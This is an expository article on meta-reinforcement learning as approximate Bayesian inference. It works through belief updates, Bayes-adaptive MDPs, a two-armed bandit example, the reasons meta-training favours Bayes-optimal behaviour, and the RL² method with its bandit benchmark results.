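# Meta-reinforcement learning as approximate Bayesian inference over tasks

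## Reinforcement learning when the task is unknown

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Bayesian reinforcement learning is an older theory of how an agent should act when it starts with only a probability distribution over the tasks it might face. Many researchers hold that an agent trained with meta-RL on enough tasks ends up acting roughly as the Bayesian theory prescribes.

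The claim that a trained agent approximates Bayesian inference over tasks has three versions, from weakest to strongest. The agent may simply act as a Bayesian agent would in the same circumstances. Its memory may also hold the information about the task that a Bayesian agent would have at that point. Or it may choose its actions by updating probabilities and planning with them. Behavioural tests cannot establish the strongest version, because a lookup table of Bayesian answers worked out beforehand would pass any such test without calculating anything.

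### Tasks, episodes and trials

A reinforcement learning task usually takes the form of a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. It also has a distribution over starting states and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent gets. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) use a racing game as their example in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The state holds a picture of the track and the car's speed, the actions are steering, speed and braking, and reaching the finish earns a reward of 1.

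A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the total reward it collects, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The optimal policy has the highest expected return. An agent that knows the transition and reward functions can compute this policy without any experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent lacks one or both of these functions, so it learns by acting, and when the task changes it often has to start again.

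Meta-RL replaces the single task with a distribution of tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz create one from the racing game by varying how slippery the track is. Every version has the same states, actions and finish line, and most driving skill carries over, but the car drifts differently in the bends. The training procedure draws a task from this distribution, lets the agent interact with it for a while, then draws another. Meta-training is the slow optimisation that adjusts the agent's parameters across many draws. Adaptation is the fast change within one draw, as the agent finds out how slippery the track is and drives accordingly. After meta-training, the researchers test the agent on tasks that were not used in training.

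An agent may get several attempts at the same task. One attempt, from a starting state to the end, is an episode, and all the episodes that the agent spends in one task before a new draw make up a trial. Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues (2021), in *VariBAD*, write H for the length of an episode and H⁺ for the longer stretch over which the agent should do well, so that H⁺ = N × H when it has N episodes. If a race lasts 200 steps and the driver gets three races on the same track, H is 200 and H⁺ is 600. A driver who cares only about the current race has little reason to test the grip in a bend, whereas one with two more races to come may gladly lose a second to learn it. (The vocabulary is not uniform. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, uses the two words the other way round: there an "episode" contains several "trials".)

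"Exploration" also has two meanings here. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a treasure hidden in tall grass. The agent can search the grass, or it can first climb a mountain from which the treasure is visible. Looking for the treasure is exploration within a task, the kind that Bayesian theory is about, and each step of it lowers the agent's return. Discovering over many treasure hunts that climbing works better than searching the grass is exploration during meta-training, when the agent's rewards don't count.

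### From prior to belief

Before the agent has seen anything of the current task, its uncertainty is the prior: a probability for each task that it might be in. In meta-RL the task distribution plays this part. Each observation then shifts the probabilities according to Bayes' rule,

b′(M) ∝ p(observation | M) × b(M),

where b(M) is the probability of task M before the observation and b′(M) the probability after it. The middle factor is the likelihood, the probability of seeing just this if M were the true task. The sign ∝ means that one rescales the results until they add up to 1. The distribution b, given everything the agent has observed in the current trial, is its belief.

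For example, suppose that arm A of a slot machine pays 1 with some fixed, unknown probability and otherwise 0, and that every value of that probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first pull. The expected payout is then 0.5. A win adds weight to the values near 1, which made the win likely, and takes weight from the values near 0. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) give the general rule in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. The belief is a Beta distribution, which is fully described by two numbers that both start at 1 for the uniform prior. Each win adds one to the first number, and each loss adds one to the second. The expected payout is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so a win on the first pull raises it to 2/3 and a loss lowers it to 1/3.

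The agent therefore needs only the counts of wins and losses, not the whole history. A win followed by a loss leads to the same belief as a loss followed by a win, so the agent would gain nothing by remembering the order. A summary that keeps everything needed for predicting or acting is called a sufficient statistic. This matters for trained agents because a network can hold all the information in the belief without storing anything that looks like a probability distribution.

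### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

A belief alone does not determine what to do. The simplest rule is to act as if the average estimate were the truth, but this rule puts no value on information, a flaw that Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* traces in the literature back to 1965. If a good option happens to look poor at first, the agent may never try it and so never learn that it is good.

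The remedy is to make the belief part of the state. Take an MDP with states s and let b be the agent's belief about which task it is in. The pair (s, b) is the new state, often called a hyper-state. When the agent takes action a, the probability of landing in s′ is the average over tasks, weighted by the belief:

P⁺(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ b(M) × P(s′ | s, a, M), summed over all tasks M.

The reward is the expected reward under the belief b. Once the agent has seen the outcome, Bayes' rule determines the new belief b′ exactly. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a version for small, discrete MDPs in which b is a table of counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The expected probability of a transition is its count divided by the total for that state and action, and each update adds one to the count for the observed transition.

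The result is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP. It is an ordinary MDP in the sense that matters: its transition and reward functions are known, since they follow from the prior and Bayes' rule. What the agent did not know about the task has become something it does know about its own situation. The usual equation for optimal values therefore applies,

V(s, b) = maxₐ E[ r + γV(s′, b′) ],

with the expectation taken under the current belief, and with V on the right having one step fewer to go. Information has no term of its own here. It enters through b′: an action that sharpens the belief leads to hyper-states from which the agent can earn more.

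A policy that solves the BAMDP is Bayes-optimal. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) gives an equivalent definition that does not mention beliefs. Among all policies that may depend on the history, a Bayes-optimal one has the lowest expected cost, or equivalently the highest expected return, averaged over tasks drawn from the prior. Because the definition averages over tasks, a Bayes-optimal policy can do worse than a cruder rule on a particular task. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) calculates exactly how various rules perform on two-armed machines. When the true payout probabilities were 0.1 and 0.3, a short-sighted rule that plans as if the current pull were its last chance to learn beat the Bayes-optimal one, which is optimal for a uniform prior that gives such poor machines no special weight.

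### Two pulls

The smallest interesting case has two arms and two remaining pulls, without discounting. Arm A is the machine above, with its payout probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Arm B pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55.

An agent that acts on averages compares 0.5 with 0.55 and pulls B. Pulling B reveals nothing about A, so it pulls B again, for an expected total of 1.10. Now let the agent try A first. It earns 0.5 on average. Half the time it wins, A's expected payout rises to 2/3, and it stays with A. The other half it loses, A drops to 1/3, and it moves to B. The total is

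0.5 + 0.5 × (2/3) + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108.

With two pulls left, trying A first is slightly better. The agent gives up 0.05 in expected reward on the first pull but gains slightly more than that on average on the second, entirely from cases where the first pull leads it to prefer A to B. With one pull left, there is no later pull to improve, so B is the better choice, at 0.55 against 0.5. The best action changes with the number of pulls left, even though the belief about A is the same.

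The balance between exploration and exploitation depends a good deal on the prior and the number of pulls. The table compares always pulling B with trying A once and then acting optimally.

| What the agent believes about A | Pulls left | Always B | A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any probability equally likely | 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Any probability equally likely | 2 | 1.10 | 1.108 |
| Any probability equally likely | 3 | 1.65 | 1.725 |
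| The same, after nine wins and nine losses | 2 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| A always pays or never pays, with even odds | 2 | 1.10 | 1.275 |

A third pull makes the advantage of trying A nine times as large, because the agent can now use a good discovery twice. In the last two rows, A's expected payout is still 0.5 and only the uncertainty about it changes. After eighteen earlier pulls, one more win raises the estimate to 11/21, about 0.52, which is still below 0.55. The agent would return to B whatever happened, so testing A is worthless. If A either always pays or never pays, a single pull shows which. How much an agent should explore therefore depends on the prior and the time left, and an agent that is wrong about either will explore too much or too little.

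This is also why a Bayes-optimal agent does not try to learn everything. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that it is "not optimal to indiscriminately reduce all uncertainty". The agent seeks information only when it can raise later return enough to make up for the reward lost in getting it. Not knowing the task still lowers the agent's expected return. Someone who knew A's probability in advance would earn 1.30 on average over the two pulls, which no exploration strategy can match. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, state more generally that the return of the optimal policy for the known task is an upper bound on the return the Bayes-optimal policy can expect. The two become equal once there is nothing left to learn. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*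 (2022) calls the number of steps this takes in the worst case the "information horizon", and many trials end long before reaching it.

### Why exact solutions stop at small problems

The calculation above needed only three hyper-states where the agent had a choice: the start, after a win and after a loss. For an MDP with |S| states where any state can follow any other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put the number of reachable hyper-states after t steps on the order of |S|ᵗ. With ten states and ten steps, there are about ten billion.

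Some problems larger than toy examples can also be solved exactly. For a two-armed bandit with both win probabilities unknown, four counts (wins and losses on each arm) describe the belief, so the number of hyper-states grows with the fourth power of the number of pulls instead of exponentially. Earlier papers had reported exact results for at most 150 pulls, and textbooks called the problem hopeless. Jacko solved it for 4,440 pulls on a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, though the largest cases took days. Such problems are useful in meta-RL research because researchers can compare a trained agent directly with the exact solution.

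In their VariBAD paper, Zintgraf and colleagues name three difficulties that arise beyond these simple cases. The first is specifying a family of possible tasks, since for a robot or a video game we usually do not know what form the unknown transition and reward functions take. The second is updating the agent's belief. Counting works for slot machines and small discrete MDPs because the posterior keeps the same form as the prior. This no longer holds when a neural network links the unknown task parameters to the data, and according to *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025), the network's non-linearity makes the necessary integral impossible to compute exactly. The third is planning, because even an agent with a perfect belief would still have to look ahead over both its possible future beliefs and its possible future states.

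### From Bellman to tree search

The problem predates the field. William Thompson posed a Bayesian version of the two-armed problem in 1933, with medical treatments in mind. By the Second World War it was so well known for its difficulty that, as the statistician Peter Whittle later told it, someone proposed dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". In 1956 Richard Bellman showed how it could be solved with dynamic programming, his method of working backwards from the future. By Jacko's account, Bellman took one arm's payout as known, as in the example above, but allowed endless pulls with discounted rewards. Three years later Bellman and Robert Kalaba described the "hyperstate", which joins the state of the system to the information gathered so far. Duff and Barto judge that this resolved the conflict between exploring and exploiting in principle, for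 anyone willing to take a Bayesian view. In practice, the number of hyperstates grows exponentially, which Bellman called the "problem of the expanding grid".

Control theorists studied the same conflict as dual control, which Feldbaum introduced around 1961. The VariBAD paper credits the BAMDP framework to Martin (1967) and to Duff and Barto (2002). The framework's current name appears in the subtitle of Duff's 2002 dissertation, *Optimal learning*, which is about how to compute solutions. Duff suggested searching only among policies with a small, fixed number of memory states. Others simplified how each action is chosen, for example by adding an estimate of the value of information to each action's value, or by posterior sampling, which draws a single task from the belief and acts as if it were the true one.

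Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (BAMCP), by Guez and colleagues, went furthest among the planners in this line of work. Before each real action, it simulates many possible futures and stores the results in a tree whose nodes are histories. Updating the belief at every simulated step takes a lot of computation, so BAMCP instead draws one task from the current belief at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout. Simulations of tasks that make a given history more likely reach its node more often. As a result, the simulations passing through that node come from different tasks in the proportions that Bayes' rule would assign.

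Guez and colleagues proved that, with enough simulations, the values at the root of the search tree converge to those of the Bayes-optimal solution, up to a chosen numerical precision. They checked this on slot-machine problems, which have exact answers. BAMCP outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks, but by widely varying margins. Its average reward in a maze task was 965, against 818 for the best competitor. It scored 32.7 against 21.8 on a grid task called Grid10, but 387.6 against 386 on a simpler loop problem. It also handled a grid with infinitely many cells, where, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it is limited by planning time and only indirectly by the size of the state space. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which applies the method to agents that learn from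 recorded data, reports that its successes have been in problems with discrete states and actions.

BAMCP still needs a designer to write down the prior, and it repeats its search at every decision. Meta-RL moves most of that work into meta-training, though why this should favour Bayes-optimal behaviour needs a separate argument. The training procedure also has no formula for the prior, only a sample of tasks drawn from it. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* studies how to use a limited number of training tasks to find a policy whose return on new tasks is as close as possible to the Bayes-optimal return under the true distribution.

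## Why training across many tasks favours Bayes-optimal behaviour

Ordinary meta-RL training adjusts the agent's parameters to increase reward across many tasks, without applying Bayes' rule. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explained why this should still lead to Bayes-optimal behaviour. The training experience already contains the posterior in the form of frequencies, so an agent that fits this experience well enough will behave as if it had calculated the posterior itself.

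### Tasks without labels

Each round of meta-training resets the agent's memory to a fixed value, draws a task, runs a trial in it and updates the parameters to reduce the loss. The task determines what the agent observes, but the agent never receives the task's label (for example, how slippery the track is). Its output can therefore depend only on the history h, everything it has seen and done so far in the trial.

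In the two-pull example, arm A's payout probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose we run 6,000 trials, with a new machine for each, and pull A twice every time. About 3,000 trials will begin with a win, and the second pull will also win in about 2,000 of those. Counting therefore gives a win rate of 2/3 without using Bayes' rule, which gave the same probability for A after one win. The two agree because machines with higher payout probabilities supply more of the trials that begin with a win, so the payout probabilities among those trials follow the posterior distribution.

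The same holds for any history. Among all the trials that reach h, the underlying tasks occur in the proportions b(M), where b is the belief after h. If the agent now takes action a, the next observation o has probability

p(o | h, a) = Σ b(M) × p(o | M, h, a), summed over all tasks M.

This is the posterior predictive distribution, the average of the tasks' predictions weighted by the belief in each task. Ortega and colleagues therefore describe the training data as "Bayes-filtered". The planner BAMCP relies on the same fact. Meta-training, however, does the computation in advance and stores the result in the network's weights, which makes it a form of amortised inference.

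The history also includes the agent's own actions, but their probabilities drop out of the posterior over tasks. The probability of a history in task M is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the probabilities of the task's responses. Because the agent does not see the task label, its action probabilities π(a | h) are the same for every M, so they cancel when we normalise the posterior. If the actions came from someone who knew the task, each action would be evidence about the task, and the probabilities would not cancel.

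### Average return as value in the BAMDP

In meta-RL, the training objective is the average return across tasks,

J(π) = Σ p(M) × E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | M, π ], summed over all tasks M,

where p(M) is the probability of drawing task M. This sum groups trials by task. One can group the same trials by history instead. After each history and action, the expected reward is then the average over tasks weighted by b, and so is the probability of each next state. But these averages are precisely the reward and transition functions of the Bayes-adaptive MDP. J(π) is therefore the value of π in the BAMDP, starting from the prior, and this is true of every policy that depends only on the history, good or bad. Whichever policy has the highest average return across tasks also solves the BAMDP, so it is Bayes-optimal. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*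 (2025) sets out the two objectives next to each other, one as expected return over several episodes and the other as return over states that include a belief.

In the two-pull example, a procedure that keeps the policy with the higher average will therefore keep the one that tries A first, even without a bonus for exploration.

This argument depends on averaging results across tasks, which is a choice. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the Bayes-optimal policy the same way but then takes a frequentist approach. Ortega and colleagues point out that an average doesn't reflect how widely results vary, so the resulting policies don't account for risk and can be brittle when the model of the world is wrong. One remedy they mention is to change how often each task comes up according to how well the agent does on it, which amounts to changing the prior.

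### How the training signal fixes the target

The posterior is implicit in the data whatever the loss function, but the loss determines how the network learns to use it. Ortega and colleagues analyse three cases.

In the first, the network predicts observations and the loss is the log-loss, −log of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. Write ξ for the mixture distribution, which gives each sequence x the probability ξ(x) = Σ p(M) × p(x | M). Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, give a short proof that ξ is the only optimum. The average log-loss of any predictor ρ exceeds that of ξ by

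E[ log ξ(x) − log ρ(x) ],

with x drawn from ξ. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ξ to ρ, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The mixture may look like a fixed average, but it adapts: conditioned on what has happened so far, it becomes the posterior predictive distribution. It also adapts quickly. Since ξ(x) is at least p(M) × p(x | M), its total log-loss can exceed that of a predictor who knew the task by at most log(1/p(M)). With 1,000 equally likely tasks, not knowing which one it faces costs the mixture at most about ten bits over the whole sequence, however long the sequence is.

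In the second case, an expert who knows the task supplies the best action at each step, and the network learns to predict that action from the history alone. By the same reasoning, its action probabilities approach the average of the experts' choices, weighted by the belief. Drawing an action from this average gives the same action probabilities as drawing a task from the belief and doing what its expert would do, which is posterior sampling. The agent has to choose the actions during training, while the expert only provides the answers, because an expert's actions in the history would give the label away. Formally, the agent treats its own past actions as interventions, which carry no evidence about the task, and learns only from what followed them. (Transformers trained to imitate experts come up again in the section on posterior sampling.)

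The third signal is return, which trains the agent towards the Bayes-optimal policy. It is by far the hardest of the three to learn from, because no expert can show the agent what to do, and the agent should learn from the histories that the best policy would produce, but that policy is still unknown. In Ortega and colleagues' template, the network estimates the value of each action after each history. The agent acts at random at first and only gradually comes to favour actions with higher estimates, so that it tries the less promising branches before it settles on a policy. They note that other methods, such as policy gradients, would also work.

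The targets can be far apart, as in the two-pull example. An expert who knows the machine pulls A whenever its payout probability is above 0.55, which is true of 45% of machines.

| Training signal | What a perfectly trained network outputs before the first pull | Average total over two pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss on payouts | Predicted payouts of 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B | 1.10, if the agent always pulls the arm with the higher prediction |
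| Log-loss on the expert's actions | A with probability 0.45, B with probability 0.55 | 1.074 |
| Return | A | 1.108 |

The imitator does worse here than an agent that never tries A. It pulls A 45% of the time even on the last pull, when information is no longer useful, because the experts it imitates never needed information. Posterior sampling does better over longer trials, but Ortega and colleagues add that an agent which redraws its guess at every step can switch erratically between different experts' behaviour. They suggest updating the belief less often, for instance once per episode.

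### The coin predictor

Prediction of coin tosses shows what the trained network's memory has to do. If every bias of the coin is equally likely in advance, the mixture predictor is the rule that gave arm A's expected payout, with heads in place of wins:

p(heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use this rule, known as the Laplace predictor, as the exact Bayesian solution in the coin experiments of *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*.

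A recurrent network is a state machine. At each toss, a fixed function takes the result and the previous memory state, and returns a prediction and a new memory state. The smallest machine that makes Bayes-optimal predictions for the coin has pairs of counts, (heads, tails), as its states, and each toss adds one to the matching count. Starting from (0, 0), HT passes through (1, 0) and TH through (0, 1), and both end in (1, 1). The 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses end in only eleven states.

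The counts are a sufficient statistic, and moving from one state to the next is the Bayesian update, although the machine never multiplies a prior by a likelihood. The weights stay fixed, so all adaptation takes place in the memory state.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice much like the one the theory predicts. This evidence is a single plot of one network, and systematic comparisons with exact solutions came later. The order of the tosses carries no information about the coin, which lets many histories share a state. When a task distribution lacks such symmetries, the number of histories the network must tell apart grows exponentially with trial length.

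### When the argument applies

The result so far concerns the policy with the highest average return. In practice, training produces that policy only if several conditions are met.

Genewein and colleagues (2023) name two conditions for Bayes-optimal behaviour. The network must be able to represent the Bayes-optimal solution, and training must converge to it. A network without memory fails the first condition however large it is. They prove that no memoryless predictor can match the Bayesian mixture when, for example, the tasks include two coins with different biases, because its forecast for a given step is the same whatever came before. Performance also fell sharply when Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, replaced the recurrent memory with a short window of recent steps, and on some tasks longer windows restored only part of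 it. Even the best policy that such a network can represent need not resemble the Bayes-optimal one.

Convergence is a more serious worry for control than for prediction. With log-loss, the gap from the optimal loss measures how far the predictions are from Bayesian ones, so a network with a nearly optimal loss must be nearly Bayesian on average. In control, a nearly optimal return doesn't guarantee nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour. In the two-pull example, always pulling B earns more than 99% of the optimal return but never explores. The benefit of exploring is also hard to detect, because it would take about 60,000 independent trials of each policy for the difference in average return to reach twice its standard error. Similarly, in the treasure hunt in the tall grass, an agent that never happens to climb the mountain in training gets no evidence that climbing is worthwhile.

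The results of RL², the recurrent method described in the next section, fit this worry. According to Hoppmann and Scholz, it reached Bayes-optimal behaviour on simple bandits, but in earlier experiments on simulated locomotion and on the robot-arm benchmark Meta-World it improved slightly at first and then learned almost nothing more. They suspect that it is hard for a single recurrent network to cover the best strategies for all the tasks. They also mention evidence that RL² does better with a newer optimisation algorithm than with its original one, so the training probably causes at least part of the shortfall. Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models "will get closer and closer to the Bayesian ideal" as they improve. This follows mathematically for prediction on the training distribution if "improve" means a lower log-loss, but it is less certain for agents that learn from return.

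Resetting the agent's memory between trials discards evidence about the old task and returns the agent's belief to the prior. The reset should come at the end of the trial, not after each episode, so that the agent can use what it learned in earlier episodes. Without any reset, the agent can still be interpreted as Bayesian, but it must also infer when the task has changed. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of coin flips whose bias changed without warning, and reported in 2023 that the best networks came close to exact Bayesian algorithms that infer the changes.

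A reset may even happen by accident. Ortega and colleagues consider a network with finitely many memory states that reads an endless stream of data. It must return to at least one of those states repeatedly. Each return acts as a reset, and the stretches in between act as trials from different tasks. Such a network could pick up adaptive behaviour even though nobody designed it to or chose the "task distribution".

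The number of training tasks matters because an agent can only be Bayes-optimal for the distribution it was trained on. If it trains repeatedly on the same n tasks, that distribution gives each of them probability 1/n and every other task probability zero. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* considers a goal hidden somewhere on a half-circle. Under the true distribution, the Bayes-optimal agent sweeps along the arc until it finds the goal, but an agent trained on ten goals has reason to check only those ten places.

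The paper puts a bound on this kind of loss. Suppose that f is the true prior and g an estimate of it, and that the agent is Bayes-optimal for g. Its expected cost under f then exceeds the minimum by at most

2 × C × T × ‖f − g‖₁,

where C is the largest cost of a single step, T the number of steps, and ‖f − g‖₁ the total difference between the two densities. For goals that vary continuously, a prior made of n isolated points is as far from the truth as this measure allows, no matter how large n is. The proposed method therefore spreads a little probability around each training task before it trains the agent. For a reasonably smooth prior with d task parameters, the bound then shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2+d)), leaving out a logarithmic factor. Halving it takes 8 times as many tasks when there is one parameter and about 4,000 times as many when there are ten.

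These are worst-case figures, and the half-circle was much easier. In the 2022 experiments, a version of VariBAD confined to a fixed set of training tasks failed on new goals after training on 10 tasks, but did nearly as well as possible after training on 40. Spreading the probability gave a modest improvement with 20 and 30 tasks. The number of training tasks needed thus depends mainly on how many ways the tasks can vary, and much less on the number of states and actions.

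Even unlimited training tasks are of limited help if the test tasks come from a different distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the average return on the sampled training tasks from the average over the distribution they were drawn from, and defines a further error for such test tasks. More training tasks close the gap between the two averages but do not remove the further error. An agent may be perfectly Bayesian and still do badly if its prior is misspecified, and how badly depends on the method and the tasks.

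### What the memory must contain

The classical results show only that a belief is sufficient for acting optimally, as Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. So even if every condition holds and the agent is exactly Bayes-optimal, these results don't prove that its memory must hold a posterior. Nayebi then asks what good performance makes necessary.

In Nayebi's set-up, the agent sees some history and must bet on whether a certain event will occur if it carries out a given sequence of actions. Suppose the event has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after another, and the agent's memory is in the same state after both. The agent has to bet the same way in both cases, so however it bets, its average chance of winning across the two is 50%, a third less than the 75% it could have had. Low average regret therefore requires the memory to be in different states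 after such histories, but histories that never call for different bets can share a state, even if the beliefs after them differ.

An observer also cannot infer the probabilities from the bets. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bet is the same on every such test although the probabilities differ. Similarly, on the last pull of the slot machine, the agent needs to know only whether A's expected payout is above 0.55, which it can store in one bit of memory. An observer could recover the probabilities by offering bets at many different odds. *General agents contain world models* (2025) had already argued that one can extract a predictive model of the environment from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent, but according to Nayebi that result was for fully observed environments. An agent that does not know its task is in the harder, partially observed case.

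The second version of the Bayesian claim, that the memory holds the information in the belief, therefore follows only for the parts of the belief that affect what the agent should do. A network trained on log-loss must keep more of the belief than one trained on return, because every predicted probability has to be right. It still does not need to distinguish two tasks that lead to the same observations. The argument concerns only the outputs that follow each history, so it does not support the third version, that the agent computes as a Bayesian would.

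The memory may also hold more than it needs. Mikulik and colleagues give the example of heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which have the same counts and so the same correct prediction. A trained network may still keep the two sequences in different states, because the loss doesn't reward merging them. According to Ortega and colleagues, networks that start from different random weights can end up with different state machines. Traces of the order of the tosses in a network's memory therefore don't count against the Bayesian account of its behaviour.

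The argument also doesn't establish how the agent will behave after histories that it did not reach in training. The average return weights each history by how often the agent reaches it. An agent that has learned to pull A first gets the same score whatever it would do after pulling B first, so its behaviour in that branch depends on how the network happens to generalise. The same problem arises with sequences longer than those in training. The networks that Genewein and colleagues tested in 2023 had trained on 256 steps, and all of them lost accuracy as the sequences grew longer, up to 4,096 steps. After a thousand heads in a row, the Laplace predictor gives the next head a probability of 1,001/1,002. A network trained on ten tosses could output almost anything there and still be optimal on its training objective.

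## RL²: recurrent memory as an implicit belief

Two groups put this argument into practice at about the same time. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on many tasks and left all adaptation to the network's memory. The name stands for fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning. Slow learning adjusts the weights during meta-training, and fast learning happens in the memory while the weights stay fixed. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind developed nearly the same method with a different recurrent network and training algorithm. Later papers often call both methods "RL²".

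### What the network receives and what it keeps

At each step the RL² network receives the current state, the action it has just taken, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. A policy for a known MDP needs only the state, and the other inputs provide evidence about the task. For example, the same steering carries a car further out in a bend on a slippery track, but the network can learn from this only if it knows how it steered. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the inputs, performance on every bandit task fell to chance.

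The network combines each new input xₜ with its previous memory state and chooses an action from the result:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), with action probabilities π(a | hₜ).

Meta-training determines f and π, which then stay the same for every task. In Duan and colleagues' bandit experiments, h had 256 units.

The memory state carries over from one episode to the next because the task stays the same, and it resets to its initial value only when the trial ends. Duan and colleagues also tried clearing part of the memory after each episode and found no improvement.

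The RL² paper tested whether the agent carried information from one episode to the next in small mazes, which it saw only through first-person images. The target stayed in place for two episodes. Successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the agent was using what it had found. However, it sometimes searched again for a target it had already reached. It also did not improve further when it got more episodes than in training, with an average of 42.6 steps in the third episode and 43.9 in the fifth.

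### Training on the return of a whole trial

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the weights. Both groups used policy gradients, which make an action more likely if things went better than expected after it. After a batch of trials, the basic update is

change in weights ∝ Σ Aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ), summed over all steps.

The gradient ∇ log π gives the direction to move the weights to make action aₜ more likely. The advantage Aₜ estimates the return from that step onwards, minus what a second network, the baseline, predicted. Because this return runs to the end of the trial, a detour in the first maze episode gets credit for a shorter path in the second. The gradient also passes back through earlier memory updates, so training shapes what the network stores as well as how it acts. Duan and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each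 update changes the policy.

The training objective depends on which rewards count toward the return. RL² counts rewards from the first step. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes a variant that excludes the first K episodes of each trial. Poor results in those episodes then don't lower the return, so the agent can take more risks while exploring.

### Where the prior, the belief and the policy are

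A Bayesian agent has a prior, a rule for updating its belief, and a policy that maps beliefs to actions. In RL², the designer supplies the prior only as a source of sample tasks, and the prior affects the agent through the weights. The memory state hₜ replaces the belief, and f replaces Bayes' rule. The output layer turns the memory state into action probabilities without searching through possible futures. The system contains no list of tasks with their probabilities, and its weights can't be separated into those that encode the prior and those that encode the update rule. Beck and colleagues call such methods "black box", in contrast to methods that first infer the task and then act on the result.

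Wang and colleagues showed the effect of the prior by changing the training tasks while keeping the network and training algorithm the same. In one set of two-armed machines, the payout probabilities always added up to 1, so pulling either arm also gave evidence about the other. Agents trained on these linked arms did about as well on them as Gittins indices, a strong classical method described below, and better than agents trained on independent arms. The agents trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms.

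How the network calculates its choices is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues also used a two-step task from neuroscience, in which each of two actions usually leads to its own second state, but in a quarter of cases to the other's. One second state pays off 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose that a reward follows one of the rare transitions. An agent that simply repeats rewarded actions will choose the same action again, while one that plans with the transition probabilities will switch, since the other action leads to the good state more often. The trained network switched, although its training algorithm did no planning. This looks like evidence of planning, but Wang and colleagues suspected otherwise, because a system without planning can make the same choices if its memory represents the situation suitably. (A later section covers the comparison by Mikulik and colleagues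 of such networks' memory states with exact Bayesian ones.)

### The bandit results

Duan and colleagues' main test used slot machines with 5, 10 or 50 arms and trials of 10, 100 or 500 pulls. They drew each arm's payout probability uniformly between 0 and 1. They averaged total reward over 1,000 new machines and tuned the competing methods separately for each setting. The two Bayesian competitors, Thompson sampling and Gittins indices, used the true prior. UCB1, which is not Bayesian, pulls the arm with the highest sum of estimated payout and a margin for uncertainty.

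| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

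RL² matched or beat the hand-designed methods in short trials but fell behind in long ones. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it still beat Thompson sampling, but its improvement over random play was only 88% as large as that of Gittins. Wang and colleagues' agent, trained on 20,000 two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each, also beat Thompson sampling and did worse than Gittins. Their result is the average of the best five of 100 training configurations, so it overstates typical performance.

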